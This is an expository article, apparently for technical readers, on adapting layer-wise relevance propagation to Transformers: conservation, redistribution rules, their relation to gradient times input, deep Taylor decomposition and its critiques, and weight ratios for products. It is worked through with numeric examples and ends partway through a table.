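# Layer-wise relevance propagation for Transformers: conservation, weight ratios and redistribution rules

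## What is being explained: a Transformer's output and its parts

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a neural network, such as its score for a candidate next word, by dividing that number backward through the layers until each input has a share. Researchers devised LRP for image classifiers in 2015 and have since adapted it in several ways to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. These adaptations can give different answers for the same model and sentence because of a few Transformer operations that the original rules did not cover.

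### Contributions to a score

LRP is an attribution method. It estimates how much each input, or each internal part of a model, contributed to one particular prediction. The easiest case is a model that only adds. Suppose a program rates film reviews by starting each one at 0.5 points, adding 2 for the word "brilliant" and subtracting 1 for "slow". A review with both words scores 1.5, and the attribution is the list of terms in that sum: 2 for "brilliant", −1 for "slow", and a bias term of 0.5 that belongs to no word. In any such model, an input $x_i$ with weight $w_i$ contributes $w_i x_i$. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, which applies LRP to the way people walk, introduces the method as an extension of this decomposition to models that do more than add.

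An input's contribution to the score differs from the score's sensitivity to that input. If a review lacks the word "slow", the word contributes nothing, but inserting it would still lower the score by a point. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) drew this contrast when comparing LRP with scoring each input by the squared derivative of the output. The derivative measures how steeply the score would change, whereas LRP divides the score itself among the inputs.

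The score is usually a logit, the raw number that a network assigns to an option before it converts all such numbers into probabilities. A classifier has one logit per class. A language model has one per token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of one. Arras and colleagues start from the logit of the class they want to explain, and Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, start from the highest logit at each step of a translation. A probability would be more awkward to divide, since it also moves when the scores of rival words move. (Logits have an oddity of their own: adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged, so part of a logit's size may have no bearing on which word the model prefers.)

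### Neurons, layers and the origin of LRP

A neural network consists of many small units, its neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds a bias and passes the sum through an activation function $g$:

$$z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j, \qquad x_j = g(z_j)$$

A common choice for $g$ is rectification, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Without activation functions, a stack of layers would reduce to one weighted sum, and attribution would be as easy as in the film-review example. Activation functions make an input's effect depend on the other inputs. For example, a rectifying neuron with inputs 2 and 1 and weights 1 and −3 has the sum −1 and outputs 0, so neither input reaches the next layer through it. If the second input falls to zero, the neuron outputs 2, the full value of the first input.

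*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP to find which pixels of a picture led a classifier to report, say, a cat. Each pixel receives a relevance score, positive if it is evidence for the cat and negative if it is evidence against, and a heatmap displays the scores. To compute them, LRP passes each neuron's relevance back to the neurons that feed it, keeping the total the same from layer to layer (the conservation principle). The paper tests the method on handwritten digits and on a pre-trained network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories.

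Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints, not as one algorithm, and they point out that algorithms with different results can all satisfy them. For ordinary neurons this freedom caused few problems, because the terms $x_i w_{ij}$ provide an obvious way to divide the relevance. Arras and colleagues could apply the method to text in 2016 with few changes, using a network that sorted newsgroup posts by topic. They calculated a word's relevance by adding up the relevance of all the numbers that represent it. The Transformer was harder because the original version of LRP does not apply directly to its attention layers, as Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) note in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*.

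### The parts of a Transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer for machine translation. Language models have since changed many details but kept its basic structure. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this structure by following a single token through it.

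The model first looks up the token's embedding in a table. The embedding is a vector of learned numbers (512 in the standard 2017 model), which then passes through the layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block computes an output from the vector and adds it back to the vector. Because of this addition, called a residual connection, no block overwrites the original embedding.

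The attention block is the only place where tokens exchange information. It contains several attention heads that work side by side. A head derives three vectors from each token by multiplying the token's current vector by learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the head multiplies that token's query with the key of every token it may look at (in a language model, the token itself and those before it). Each of these products, divided by the square root of the key's length, is an attention score. The softmax then turns the scores $s_j$ into attention weights $a_j$, which are positive and sum to 1:

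$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

The head thus takes a weighted average of the value vectors $v_j$, and another learned matrix maps the result back to the size of the token's vector. The input affects this result through the value path, which supplies the vectors, and the query–key path, which determines their weights.

The feed-forward block treats each token separately. Its ordinary neurons compute a weighted sum, apply an activation function and compute a second weighted sum. Normalisation, which most recent models apply just before each block, keeps the vectors at a steady scale. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and other later models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both would be weighted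 sums if the divisor were a fixed number, but it depends on every entry of the vector.

A last matrix turns the final token's vector into logits. Since blocks only add to this vector, Ferrando and colleagues can write a logit as a sum with one term for each attention head, one for each feed-forward block and one for the token's own embedding (leaving the final normalisation aside). This sum attributes the logit to parts of the model, but it does not show which input words were behind each term, because what a head near the top adds depends on what the layers below have put into its input vectors. To attribute the logit to input words, relevance has to pass back through every operation.

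| Part | What it computes | Kind of arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key, value, output and logit matrices | Weighted sums of a vector's entries | Sum with fixed weights |
| Residual connection | Block's output plus its input | Plain addition |
| Feed-forward block | Weighted sum, activation function, weighted sum | Ordinary neurons |
| Attention scores | Query times key | Product of two computed quantities |
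| Softmax | Exponentials divided by their total | Every output depends on every input |
| Attention output | Attention weight times value, summed | Sum of products of computed quantities |
| Normalisation | A vector divided by its own spread or size | Quotient of two computed quantities |

The neuron of Bach and colleagues covers the matrices, the residual connections and the feed-forward blocks. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) say in *AttnLRP* that the standard LRP rules do not adequately fit the softmax, the multiplication of computed quantities or layer normalisation.

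### An attention head with numbers

A head that attends to two tokens is enough to show the problem. Every query, key and value is a single number, so dividing by the square root of their dimension has no effect. The head is updating a token whose query is 1. The two tokens have keys ln 3 (about 1.10) and 0, and values 2 and 4.

| | Key | Attention score (query × key) | Exponential | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
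|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | ln 3 | ln 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Token 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.0 |

The exponentials sum to 4, so the weights are 3/4 and 1/4. The output is 1.5 + 1.0 = 2.5. This example has no further layer, so 2.5 serves as the logit, and the task is to divide it among the query, the two keys and the two values.

### What the attention weights leave out

Attention weights alone don't measure how much each token contributes to the output, because the contribution also depends on the token's value. In the example head, the first token has a weight of 0.75 but supplies only 1.5 of the 2.5, or 60%, because its value is half as large as the second token's. Attention weights are also always between 0 and 1, so they can't show whether a token raises or lowers the output. If the second value were −4 instead of 4, the second token would contribute −1 and the output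 would be 0.5, but its weight would still be 0.25.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) found in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that this matters in BERT, an early Transformer that reads whole passages. BERT gives large attention weights to the separator tokens between passages, but these tokens contribute little once each weight is multiplied by the length of the vector it applies to. Larger weights on separators tended to go with shorter vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

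The direction of a vector matters as well as its length. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) measures how far each token's weighted value vector points along the output of its attention layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, the attention weight alone accounted for 5.5% of the variance in this contribution. Much of the mismatch comes from the first token of a text, which receives a lot of attention but contributes little. Excluding that token raises the figure to 44.9%, and also taking direction into account raises it to 83.4%. Shrinking the first token's value vectors toward zero nevertheless made the model's predictions steadily worse, apparently because those vectors counteract a drift that many small attention weights would otherwise produce.

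These corrections repair the account of a single head or layer but do not connect it to the output being explained. The translation model of Vaswani and colleagues computes logits for about 37,000 tokens from the same attention weights, so the weights cannot explain why one token scored high and another low. Achtibat and colleagues make this objection and add that attention weights leave out the model's other components, including the feed-forward blocks, where other researchers have located factual knowledge. The weights also do not show how much a given head matters. Voita and colleagues criticise earlier work on translation models for averaging attention over heads, or taking the maximum, as though all heads had equal influence. They used LRP to measure how the heads' influence differs.

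Whether attention weights explain anything at all is an older and less settled dispute. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. The weights correlated only modestly with other measures of importance. In one film review, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" left the prediction unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the trained model would not produce such substitute weights, and that attention may be one explanation without being the only one. They also showed that on some of the datasets a model with equal weights on every word did about as well as one with learned weights (an F1 score, a measure of accuracy, of 0.960 against 0.964 on news articles), which makes those datasets a poor test for either side. *Attention Degradation,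 Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested.

Jain and Wallace found that attention weights agreed much better with a gradient-based measure of importance when they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word in isolation. In a recurrent network, attention is applied to vectors that already mix in information from neighbouring words. The finding seems to carry over to Transformers, whoever is right, because their attention is also applied to mixed vectors from the second layer on. A large weight on a position therefore need not mean that the word originally at that position mattered.

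So in the example head, 1.5 and 1.0 are better shares than 0.75 and 0.25. But they still take the attention weights as given, and the head computed those weights from the query and the keys. If the first key had been 0 like the second, both weights would have been 0.5 and the output would have been 3. The first token's value added 1.5 to the output, while its key lowered the output from 3 to 2.5 by shifting attention toward the smaller value. Any method of dividing the score must specify whether the key receives some of the relevance, and with what sign.

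The rule for ordinary neurons divides a sum whose weights are fixed, but the output of an attention head is a sum of products in which one factor of each product, the attention weight, comes from a softmax. Arithmetic alone does not determine how to divide a product between the weight and the value. In 0.75 × 2, for example, doubling either factor doubles the result and setting either to zero makes it zero, so the result does not show how much of it belongs to each factor. Whatever is assigned to the weight must then be passed back through the softmax. With two tokens, raising one attention score lowers the other token's weight, while raising both scores equally changes neither weight.

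## The conservation principle and the rule for linear layers

The rules that researchers have proposed for products, softmax and normalisation all extend a simpler rule for ordinary neurons. Most of their authors also appeal to the conservation principle, which Bach and colleagues write as a chain of equal sums from the output score $f(x)$ back to the inputs:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}$$

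Here $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron $i$ in layer $l$, and layer 1 holds the inputs.

### Three strengths of conservation

The weakest form of the principle requires only that the relevance of the inputs add up to the output score. Many attribution methods meet this requirement, which has several names. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, give completeness and efficiency as synonyms, and Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, add "summation to delta". The delta is the difference between the output score and the score of a baseline input, often all zeros. Some methods divide up this difference instead of the score itself. The two totals agree if the baseline scores zero.

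"Efficiency" comes from cooperative game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payoff among the players. A player's Shapley value is how much that player raises the payoff by joining, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the payoff. It is one of four axioms, and Shapley values are the only division that satisfies all four. Conservation alone resembles efficiency without the other three axioms, so it fixes the total but not the individual shares.

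LRP asks for more than the right total at the inputs. In a stronger form of the principle, every layer has the same total. In the strongest, every neuron passes on exactly what it receives. Bach and colleagues write $R_{i\leftarrow j}$ for the message that neuron $j$ sends back to neuron $i$, and require

$$\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j} = R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}$$

Summing the first equation over all neurons $j$ and regrouping the messages by $i$ gives equal layer totals, so this form implies the other two, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose one hidden neuron has relevance 6 and is connected only to input A, while another has relevance −1 and is connected only to input B. Giving 0 to A and 5 to B keeps the layer total at 5, but B then gets credit from a neuron to which it has no connection. The per-neuron form rules this out. It also lets researchers check each component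 of a network for failures of conservation, which is how Ali and colleagues found them in attention and normalisation.

### Deriving the linear rule

Write $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ for the term that neuron $i$ adds to the sum of neuron $j$. In a model that only adds, input $i$ simply gets $z_{ij}$. A neuron in the middle of a network usually has a relevance $R_j$ that differs from its sum, because $R_j$ depends on what later layers do with the neuron's output. Bach and colleagues keep the proportions of the terms and rescale them:

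$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$$

This is the linear rule, and the fraction $z_{ij}/z_j$ is the weight ratio.

In a worked example, a network has inputs 2 and 1, two hidden ReLU neurons and no biases. Neuron A adds the inputs and outputs 3. Neuron B subtracts the second input from the first and outputs 1. The score is twice A's output minus B's, or 6 − 1 = 5. The terms 6 and −1 are the relevances of A and B. The next step divides each relevance between the inputs.

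| From | To | Weight ratio | Neuron's relevance | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Input 1 | 2/3 | 6 | 4 |
| A | Input 2 | 1/3 | 6 | 2 |
| B | Input 1 | 2/1 | −1 | −2 |
| B | Input 2 | −1/1 | −1 | 1 |

Input 1 receives a relevance of 2 and input 2 receives 3, which again add up to 5. The message from B to input 2 is positive because input 2 reduces the activation of B, a neuron that lowers the score.

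Shapley values divide the same score equally. With absent inputs set to zero, either input alone gives a score of 2 and both together give 5, so each input's Shapley value is 2.5. Both divisions are complete, meaning that the shares add up to 5. Deleting either input lowers the score by 3, but neither division gives 3 for both inputs. The linear rule gives input 1 only 2 because deleting it would push B's sum to −1, which rectification would set to 0. The rule divides the weighted sum that the network computes while its currently active neurons stay active, and doesn't account for neurons that would switch on or off.

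Because every neuron passes on all the relevance it receives, one can also follow relevance along whole paths through the network. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) builds a general theory on this. The four messages in the table correspond to the four paths from score to input. Dividing them by the score gives 0.8, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.2, which sum to 1 like probabilities, although one is negative. The relevance of any set of neurons is the sum of these values over the paths that pass through it, which makes scores from different layers comparable.

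### Residual connections and activation functions

A residual connection needs no new rule, because adding a block's output to its input is a weighted sum with both weights equal to 1. If an entry of the input is 3 and the block adds 1, three quarters of the relevance goes directly to the input and one quarter goes to the block. The block's share then passes back through the block's operations, and whatever reaches the input is added to the relevance that went there directly. If the block adds −2 instead, the sum is 1, so the input's share of the relevance is 3 times the total and the block's is −2 times.

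An activation function has one input and one output, so the full relevance passes through it. Achtibat and colleagues apply this identity rule to every operation with a single input and a single output. The activation function still affects the scores, because it determines the neuron's output and therefore the share of relevance that the neuron gets from the layer above. A rectifying neuron that outputs 0 gets no relevance, so it passes none to its inputs, even if one of them is keeping it at 0. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, object to gradient-based methods because a rectifying neuron that does not fire can still carry information.

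Bach and colleagues defend the linear rule for increasing functions that pass through zero, such as rectification and the hyperbolic tangent. A sigmoid does not pass through zero, and it outputs about 0.5 when its input is 0.01. The neuron's relevance then reflects an output of 0.5 while its terms add up to only 0.01, so the messages are about 50 times too large for the terms. Ancona and colleagues trained digit classifiers with different activation functions and found that with the sigmoid and with softplus, which is also positive at zero, the rule concentrated relevance on a few pixels and failed to give meaningful scores. GELU and SiLU, the smooth functions common in language models, pass through zero and avoid this problem.

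### What conservation leaves open

A division can conserve the score without being sensible. Bach and colleagues give an example that shares the score in proportion to the absolute size of each term. In the earlier film-review model, this would divide the score of 1.5 into 1.0 for "brilliant" and 0.5 for "slow". The total is right, but "slow" gets a positive share even though it lowered the score by a point. They suggest narrowing the choice with further constraints, for example that a larger term should not get a smaller share, but note that even this does not determine the exact values.

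Biases raise a different difficulty because they don't belong to any input. Suppose a neuron has terms 3 and 1, a bias of 1 and a relevance of 5. The linear rule sends 3 and 1 to the inputs, and the bias absorbs the remaining 1. In general, the inputs receive a fraction $1 - b_j/z_j$ of the relevance. A negative bias has the opposite effect. If the bias were −2, the sum would be 2 and the inputs would receive twice the neuron's relevance.

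Achtibat and colleagues regard the relevance absorbed by a bias as "preserved, rather than lost", because they treat the bias as an extra neuron whose output is always 1. They also describe two ways to make the inputs' relevances add up to the whole score. Spreading the bias's share equally gives 3.5 and 1.5, and leaving the bias out of the denominator gives 3.75 and 1.25. Both methods attribute to the inputs a part of the output they did not cause, since the neuron would output 1 even if both inputs were zero. For this single neuron, at least, the unadjusted figures of 3 and 1 seem more accurate, though they do not account for the whole score.

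The third difficulty arises when terms cancel. If the terms are 3 and −2.9, their sum is 0.1 and the weight ratios are 30 and −29. The ratios add up to 1, as conservation requires, but a neuron with a relevance of 1 sends out messages about 30 times as large. These large messages are harmless if the neuron's relevance is proportional to its output. For example, if the output of 0.1 enters the score with weight 2, the relevance is 0.2 and the messages are 6 and −5.8, which is what each term contributes to the score. Large messages become a problem when another rule higher in the network has assigned the neuron more relevance than its small output warrants.

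Sometimes a network has learned to cancel one input against another. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) describes data in which the first input is a signal plus a distractor and the second is the distractor alone. Weights of 1 and −1 recover the signal. If the signal is 0.1 and the distractor 2.9, the inputs are 3 and 2.9 and the terms are again 3 and −2.9. The second input contains none of the signal, yet its share is nearly as large in magnitude as the first's. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* that the linear rule implicitly assumes data without noise, in which every input direction is informative. In their test on handwritten digits, the rule's heatmaps were crisp on clean images and got worse as they added noise. Whether this is an error depends on what one wants to explain. The neuron does subtract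 the second input, so the shares describe its computation correctly, but they are a poor guide to where in the data the signal lies.

### Variants of the linear rule

The ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator, with the same sign as $z_j$, so that the ratios stay finite when the sum is near zero:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

The added number ε absorbs relevance, as a bias does. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on attribution methods, describes it as absorbing relevance when the contributions to a neuron are weak or contradictory. With ε = 0.1, a neuron with terms 3 and −2.9, which nearly cancel, loses half of its relevance, while a neuron with terms 3 and 1 loses about 2%.

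Other variants limit the influence of negative terms. The γ-rule enlarges the positive weights before computing the ratios:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_k x_k\,(w_{kj} + \gamma w_{kj}^+)}\,R_j, \qquad w_{ij}^+ = \max(0, w_{ij})$$

The γ-rule is the same as the linear rule when γ = 0. As γ grows, it approaches the z+ rule, which shares relevance among the positive terms only. Bach and colleagues' αβ-rule gives the positive terms a fixed total α and the negative terms a fixed total β, where α + β = 1. The table applies each rule to the neuron with inputs 3 and 2.9, weights 1 and −1, and a relevance of 1.

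| Rule | Share of input 1 | Share of input 2 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rule, ε = 0 | 30 | −29 | Keeps the proportions of the terms |
| ε-rule, ε = 0.1 | 15 | −14.5 | Keeps ratios finite when the sum is near zero |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 1.94 | −0.94 | Reduces noise in deep networks |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = −1 | 2 | −1 | Fixes the weight of negative evidence without leaking relevance |
| z+ rule | 1 | 0 | Gives scores without negative values |

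Achtibat and colleagues use the ε-rule for the linear layers of language models. They switch to the γ-rule for vision Transformers because attributions in those models are visibly noisy, a problem they did not observe in language models.

The z+ rule has a serious weakness. All its ratios are zero or positive, and after many layers of such ratios, the pattern that reaches the inputs is almost the same whatever enters at the top. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) demonstrated this in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, using a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects with 93% accuracy. An earlier benchmark had found that the rule highlights the right object in such pictures. Sixt and Landgraf compared 1,000 heatmaps for the correct answer with heatmaps for a wrong answer from the same category and found no visible difference. Changing the question did change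 the heatmaps, because this network mixes the question into its processing of each pair of image locations. The rule therefore highlighted the right object regardless of which answer was being explained, even though it met the conservation requirement throughout (biases aside).

### The relation to gradient × input

Bach and colleagues stress that LRP needs no derivatives and can handle activation functions that have none. That seems to separate it cleanly from gradient-based methods. The simplest of those is gradient × input, which scores each input, or each neuron in any layer, by $R_i = x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. The chain rule expresses the derivative with respect to a layer's inputs $x_i$ through the derivatives with respect to its outputs $y_j$. Multiplying by $x_i$ and replacing $\partial f/\partial y_j$ with $R_j/y_j$ gives a sum over the outputs, as Ali and colleagues show, and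 each term of that sum is a message:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i}{y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}\,R_j, \qquad \text{where } 0/0 \text{ counts as } 0$$

This redistribution rule gives input $x_i$ the fraction $x_i(\partial y_j/\partial x_i)/y_j$ of the relevance of $y_j$. For a weighted sum, the derivative is the weight $w_{ij}$, so the fraction becomes $x_i w_{ij}/y_j$, which is the linear rule. An active rectifying neuron has a derivative of 1 and an output equal to its input, so it passes on all its relevance, while an inactive neuron passes on none. In the two-layer example, the derivatives of the score are 2 − 1 = 1 for the first input and 2 + 1 = 3 for the second. Multiplying them by the inputs 2 and 1 gives 2 and 3, the same scores as before.

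Shrikumar and colleagues showed in 2016 why the agreement holds at any depth. A neuron's activation appears in the denominator at one step and in the numerator at the next, so it cancels, and only the weights along each path remain, multiplied by the input. Ancona and colleagues then covered other activation functions. They proved that the linear rule always equals gradient × input with one change: the ratio $g(z)/z$ takes the place of the derivative $g'(z)$ at every activation function. The two methods therefore coincide under these conditions:

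- Every layer uses the linear rule, with no γ, αβ or z+ variant anywhere.
- The denominator includes the bias, and the bias keeps its share.
- ε is small enough to neglect.
- Every activation function satisfies $g(z)/z = g'(z)$, as rectification does.
- Apart from activation functions, the network contains only weighted sums and max-pooling (taking the largest of several values), so it never multiplies or divides one computed quantity by another.
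- The starting relevance is the logit, taken before any softmax.

Shrikumar and colleagues require only that activation functions be piecewise linear, but this condition is slightly too weak. A function that rises to 1 and then stays flat has an output-to-input ratio of 0.5 at $z = 2$, where its derivative is 0. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) confirms the equivalence for rectifying networks in a different way, and the two methods produce the same attributions in its experiments.

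LRP is defined without gradients, but in a plain rectifying network the linear rule gives the same result as gradient × input. It therefore shares that method's weaknesses there. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) identifies saturation as one of them, where an input can matter to the output even though the derivative at its current value is zero. Ancona and colleagues even compute the ε-rule with standard gradient code, overriding the derivative of each activation function.

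Transformers violate several of the conditions. With SiLU, for example, the ratio at $z = 1$ is 0.73 and the derivative is 0.93, so the two methods already differ in the feed-forward blocks. In attention and normalisation, gradient × input no longer conserves relevance, and the choice of rule matters much more.

### Deep Taylor decomposition and its critics

With so many rules on offer, a theory that derives them would be useful. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) proposes one. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by a linear one around a reference point $\tilde{x}$:

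$$f(x) \approx f(\tilde{x}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde{x})\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

If $\tilde{x}$ is a root, a point where $f$ is zero, the terms of the sum divide $f(x)$ among the inputs. This works badly for a whole network at once because roots are hard to find, the nearest one may be an image that people cannot tell from the original, and the gradients of deep networks are noisy. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands the relevance of one neuron at a time, layer by layer. The full decomposition conserves relevance if every local expansion does.

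For a rectifying neuron, the roots are all the points at which its weighted sum is zero. Starting from the actual input and moving in a direction $v$ until the sum reaches zero leads to the rule

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{w_{ij}\,v_i}{\sum_k w_{kj}\,v_k}\,R_j$$

Each direction yields a different rule. In the example with inputs 3 and 2.9 and weights 1 and −1, any point with two equal inputs is a root. Moving along the input vector leads to (0, 0) and gives the linear rule. Changing only the input with the positive weight leads to (2.9, 2.9) and gives the z+ rule. The nearest root, (2.95, 2.95), gives the w² rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, so each input gets half. The rules differ because each uses a different root as the reference for the input. Relative to (0, 0), the first input adds 3 to the output and the second subtracts 2.9. Relative to (2.9, 2.9),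 only the first input has changed, so it gets all the relevance.

To extend this beyond one layer, the theory assumes that the relevance of each higher neuron is its activation times a positive factor that stays constant between the input and the root. Sixt and Landgraf criticize this assumption and the choice of roots. A rectifying network is linear only within regions where the same neurons stay active, so an expansion is valid only if the root lies in the same region as the input. They prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge these regions, and the rules do not keep the roots inside them. In a random three-layer network, the γ-rule with γ = 1 produced a root with the same gradient as the input in only 39% of cases, while the theory requires 100%. About 14% of its roots gave the same network output as the input, so comparing the input with them could not explain the output.

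They also argue that if the roots do not shift with small changes in the input, deep Taylor decomposition reduces to gradient × input measured from the root. If the roots do shift, they argue, the way they shift enters the formula, and a suitable choice of roots can justify any explanation.

The network in the experiment was small and untrained, but Sixt and Landgraf needed only one counterexample, and the dilemma does not depend on the experiment. Their critique undermines the theory as a reason to trust a rule, but it does not show that every rule gives bad scores. The linear rule in a rectifying network has independent support because, as Kindermans and colleagues point out, it exactly decomposes the linear function the network computes for a given input. The z+ rule lacks that support, and its heatmaps failed a direct test.

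Researchers still use the framework. Xiong and colleagues presented it in 2026 as the mathematical justification of LRP, and Achtibat and colleagues derive their Transformer rules from it in a way that avoids part of the objection. For the softmax, Achtibat and colleagues expand around the actual input instead of searching for a root, so the reference point cannot fall in the wrong region, and a bias term absorbs the remainder of the linear approximation. But they still choose the reference point themselves, and they support the resulting rules mainly with experiments.

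## Weight ratios: sharing a product in proportion to its factors

The linear rule covers how to divide a weighted sum, but not a product of two computed numbers. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017) proposed one of the earliest rules for products in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*. They wanted to see which words influence each internal state of a Chinese–English translation model. The model was a recurrent network with attention and gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply other computed numbers to control how much of a signal passes. Voita and colleagues applied the formulas to the Transformer in 2019.

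### Relevance between any two neurons

Ding and colleagues write $r_{u\leftarrow v}$ for the relevance of neuron $u$ for neuron $v$. The notation resembles the message $R_{i\leftarrow j}$, but $v$ does not have to be in the next layer up. It can be any later neuron, such as one entry of a hidden state (the vector in which a recurrent network keeps what it has read so far). The relevances of the words that influence $v$ must add up to its value:

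$$v = \sum_{\mathbf{u} \in C(v)} \sum_n r_{u_n\leftarrow v}$$

Here $C(v)$ is the set of word vectors that influence $v$, and $u_n$ is the $n$-th entry of the word vector $\mathbf{u}$. This is the weakest form of the conservation principle, with an internal neuron in place of the output score.

IN($v$) is the set of neurons that feed directly into $v$, and OUT($u$) is the set of neurons that $u$ feeds directly. The weight ratio $w_{u\to v}$ is the fraction of $v$'s relevance that goes to $u$, and its formula depends on how the network computes $v$.

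| Operation | Value of $v$ | Weight ratio $w_{u\to v}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | $\sum_{u'} W_{u',v}\,u'$ | $W_{u,v}\,u \,/ \sum_{u'} W_{u',v}\,u'$ |
| Element-wise multiplication | $\prod_{u'} u'$ | $u \,/ \sum_{u'} u'$ |
| Maximum | $\max_{u'} u'$ | 1 for the largest input, 0 for the others |

The sums and products run over all $u'$ in IN($v$). The first formula is the linear rule without a bias. The formula for the maximum agrees with gradient × input, because a small change in any input except the largest does not affect the result. If two inputs tie for the largest, each has a ratio of 1 and the relevance doubles, but exact ties are rare. Activation functions pass relevance through. Voita and colleagues keep the first two formulas and leave out the maximum.

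The local redistribution rule combines the ratios:

$$r_{u\leftarrow v} = \sum_{z \in \mathrm{OUT}(u)} w_{u\to z}\; r_{z\leftarrow v}$$

Neuron $u$ thus receives a fraction of the relevance of every neuron $z$ it feeds into. If the ratios for each $z$ add up to 1, every neuron passes on exactly the relevance it receives, which is the strongest form of conservation.

### The algorithm and its cost

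Ding and colleagues apply these formulas in two passes (their Algorithm 1). The first pass runs from the inputs to the outputs and computes the weight ratio of every connection. The second starts at the neuron to be explained, sets $r_{v\leftarrow v}$ equal to that neuron's value, and applies the redistribution rule backward through the network. The algorithm then sums the relevances of each word vector's entries to get one number per word.

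In the two-layer network from the previous section, the second pass starts at the score of 5 and gives the inputs the same relevances as before, 2 and 3. To explain hidden neuron A, which adds the two inputs, one repeats only the second pass, starting from A's value of 3, and the inputs get 2 and 1. The ratios stay the same whichever neuron one explains, because they depend on the values in the network.

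The running time is $O(|G| \times |V| \times O_{\max})$, where $|G|$ is the number of neurons in the network, $|V|$ is the number of hidden states to explain and $O_{\max}$ is the largest number of connections leaving any one neuron. The network has at most $|G| \times O_{\max}$ connections, so the method needs at most about one multiplication per connection for each hidden state. This takes more computation than reading off attention weights, which the model computes anyway, and the paper suggests parallel hardware and caching to speed it up. Each hidden state needs only one backward pass for all its entries. Because the redistribution rule is linear, starting the entries together gives the same total as explaining them one at a time and adding up the results.

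However, adding up the entries can hide a word's influence. If a word contributes 1 to one entry of a hidden state and −1 to another, its total relevance is 0. Voita and colleagues avoid this by starting from a single number, the model's highest logit.

### The case for the method

Ding and colleagues claim that relevance can link any two neurons, whereas attention weights only link source words to target words. They also claim that LRP does not require smooth or differentiable activation functions, because it uses no derivatives.

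The second advantage matters little in practice for language models, whose activation functions have derivatives almost everywhere. The first is an advantage over attention weights but not over gradients, since one can multiply any neuron's value by the derivative of a later neuron with respect to it. Still, a method that follows influence through the whole translation model can find things that attention weights leave out, and most of the paper gives examples of this.

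In one example, the source sentence says that Pakistan's president won votes of confidence in the senate and the house, but the model's translation leaves out the house. The attention weights correctly identify the Chinese word for "house" as important for the next target word, but the source's end-of-sentence marker has a higher relevance score for the attention output. Later in the network, that marker and the already translated word "senate" contribute most to the choice of the next word. In another example, the model writes "the history of the history of the history", and the relevance scores suggest that the English words already produced contributed to the repetition, which attention over the source sentence could not have shown.

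These explanations are plausible, but the paper does not test them, for example by deleting a supposedly influential word and translating again. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) points out that the method had been "validated only visually". It is also unclear why, for most target words, nearly all the context words had high relevance for the model's hidden state. The model may really draw on all of them, but weight ratios far outside the range from 0 to 1, which the product formula can produce, could also inflate the scores.

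### The product ratio in the example head

In the example head, the linear rule divides the output of 2.5 into 1.5 for the first product and 1.0 for the second. The product ratio then divides each share between that product's attention weight and value.

| | Product | Sum of factors | Share of the attention weight | Share of the value |
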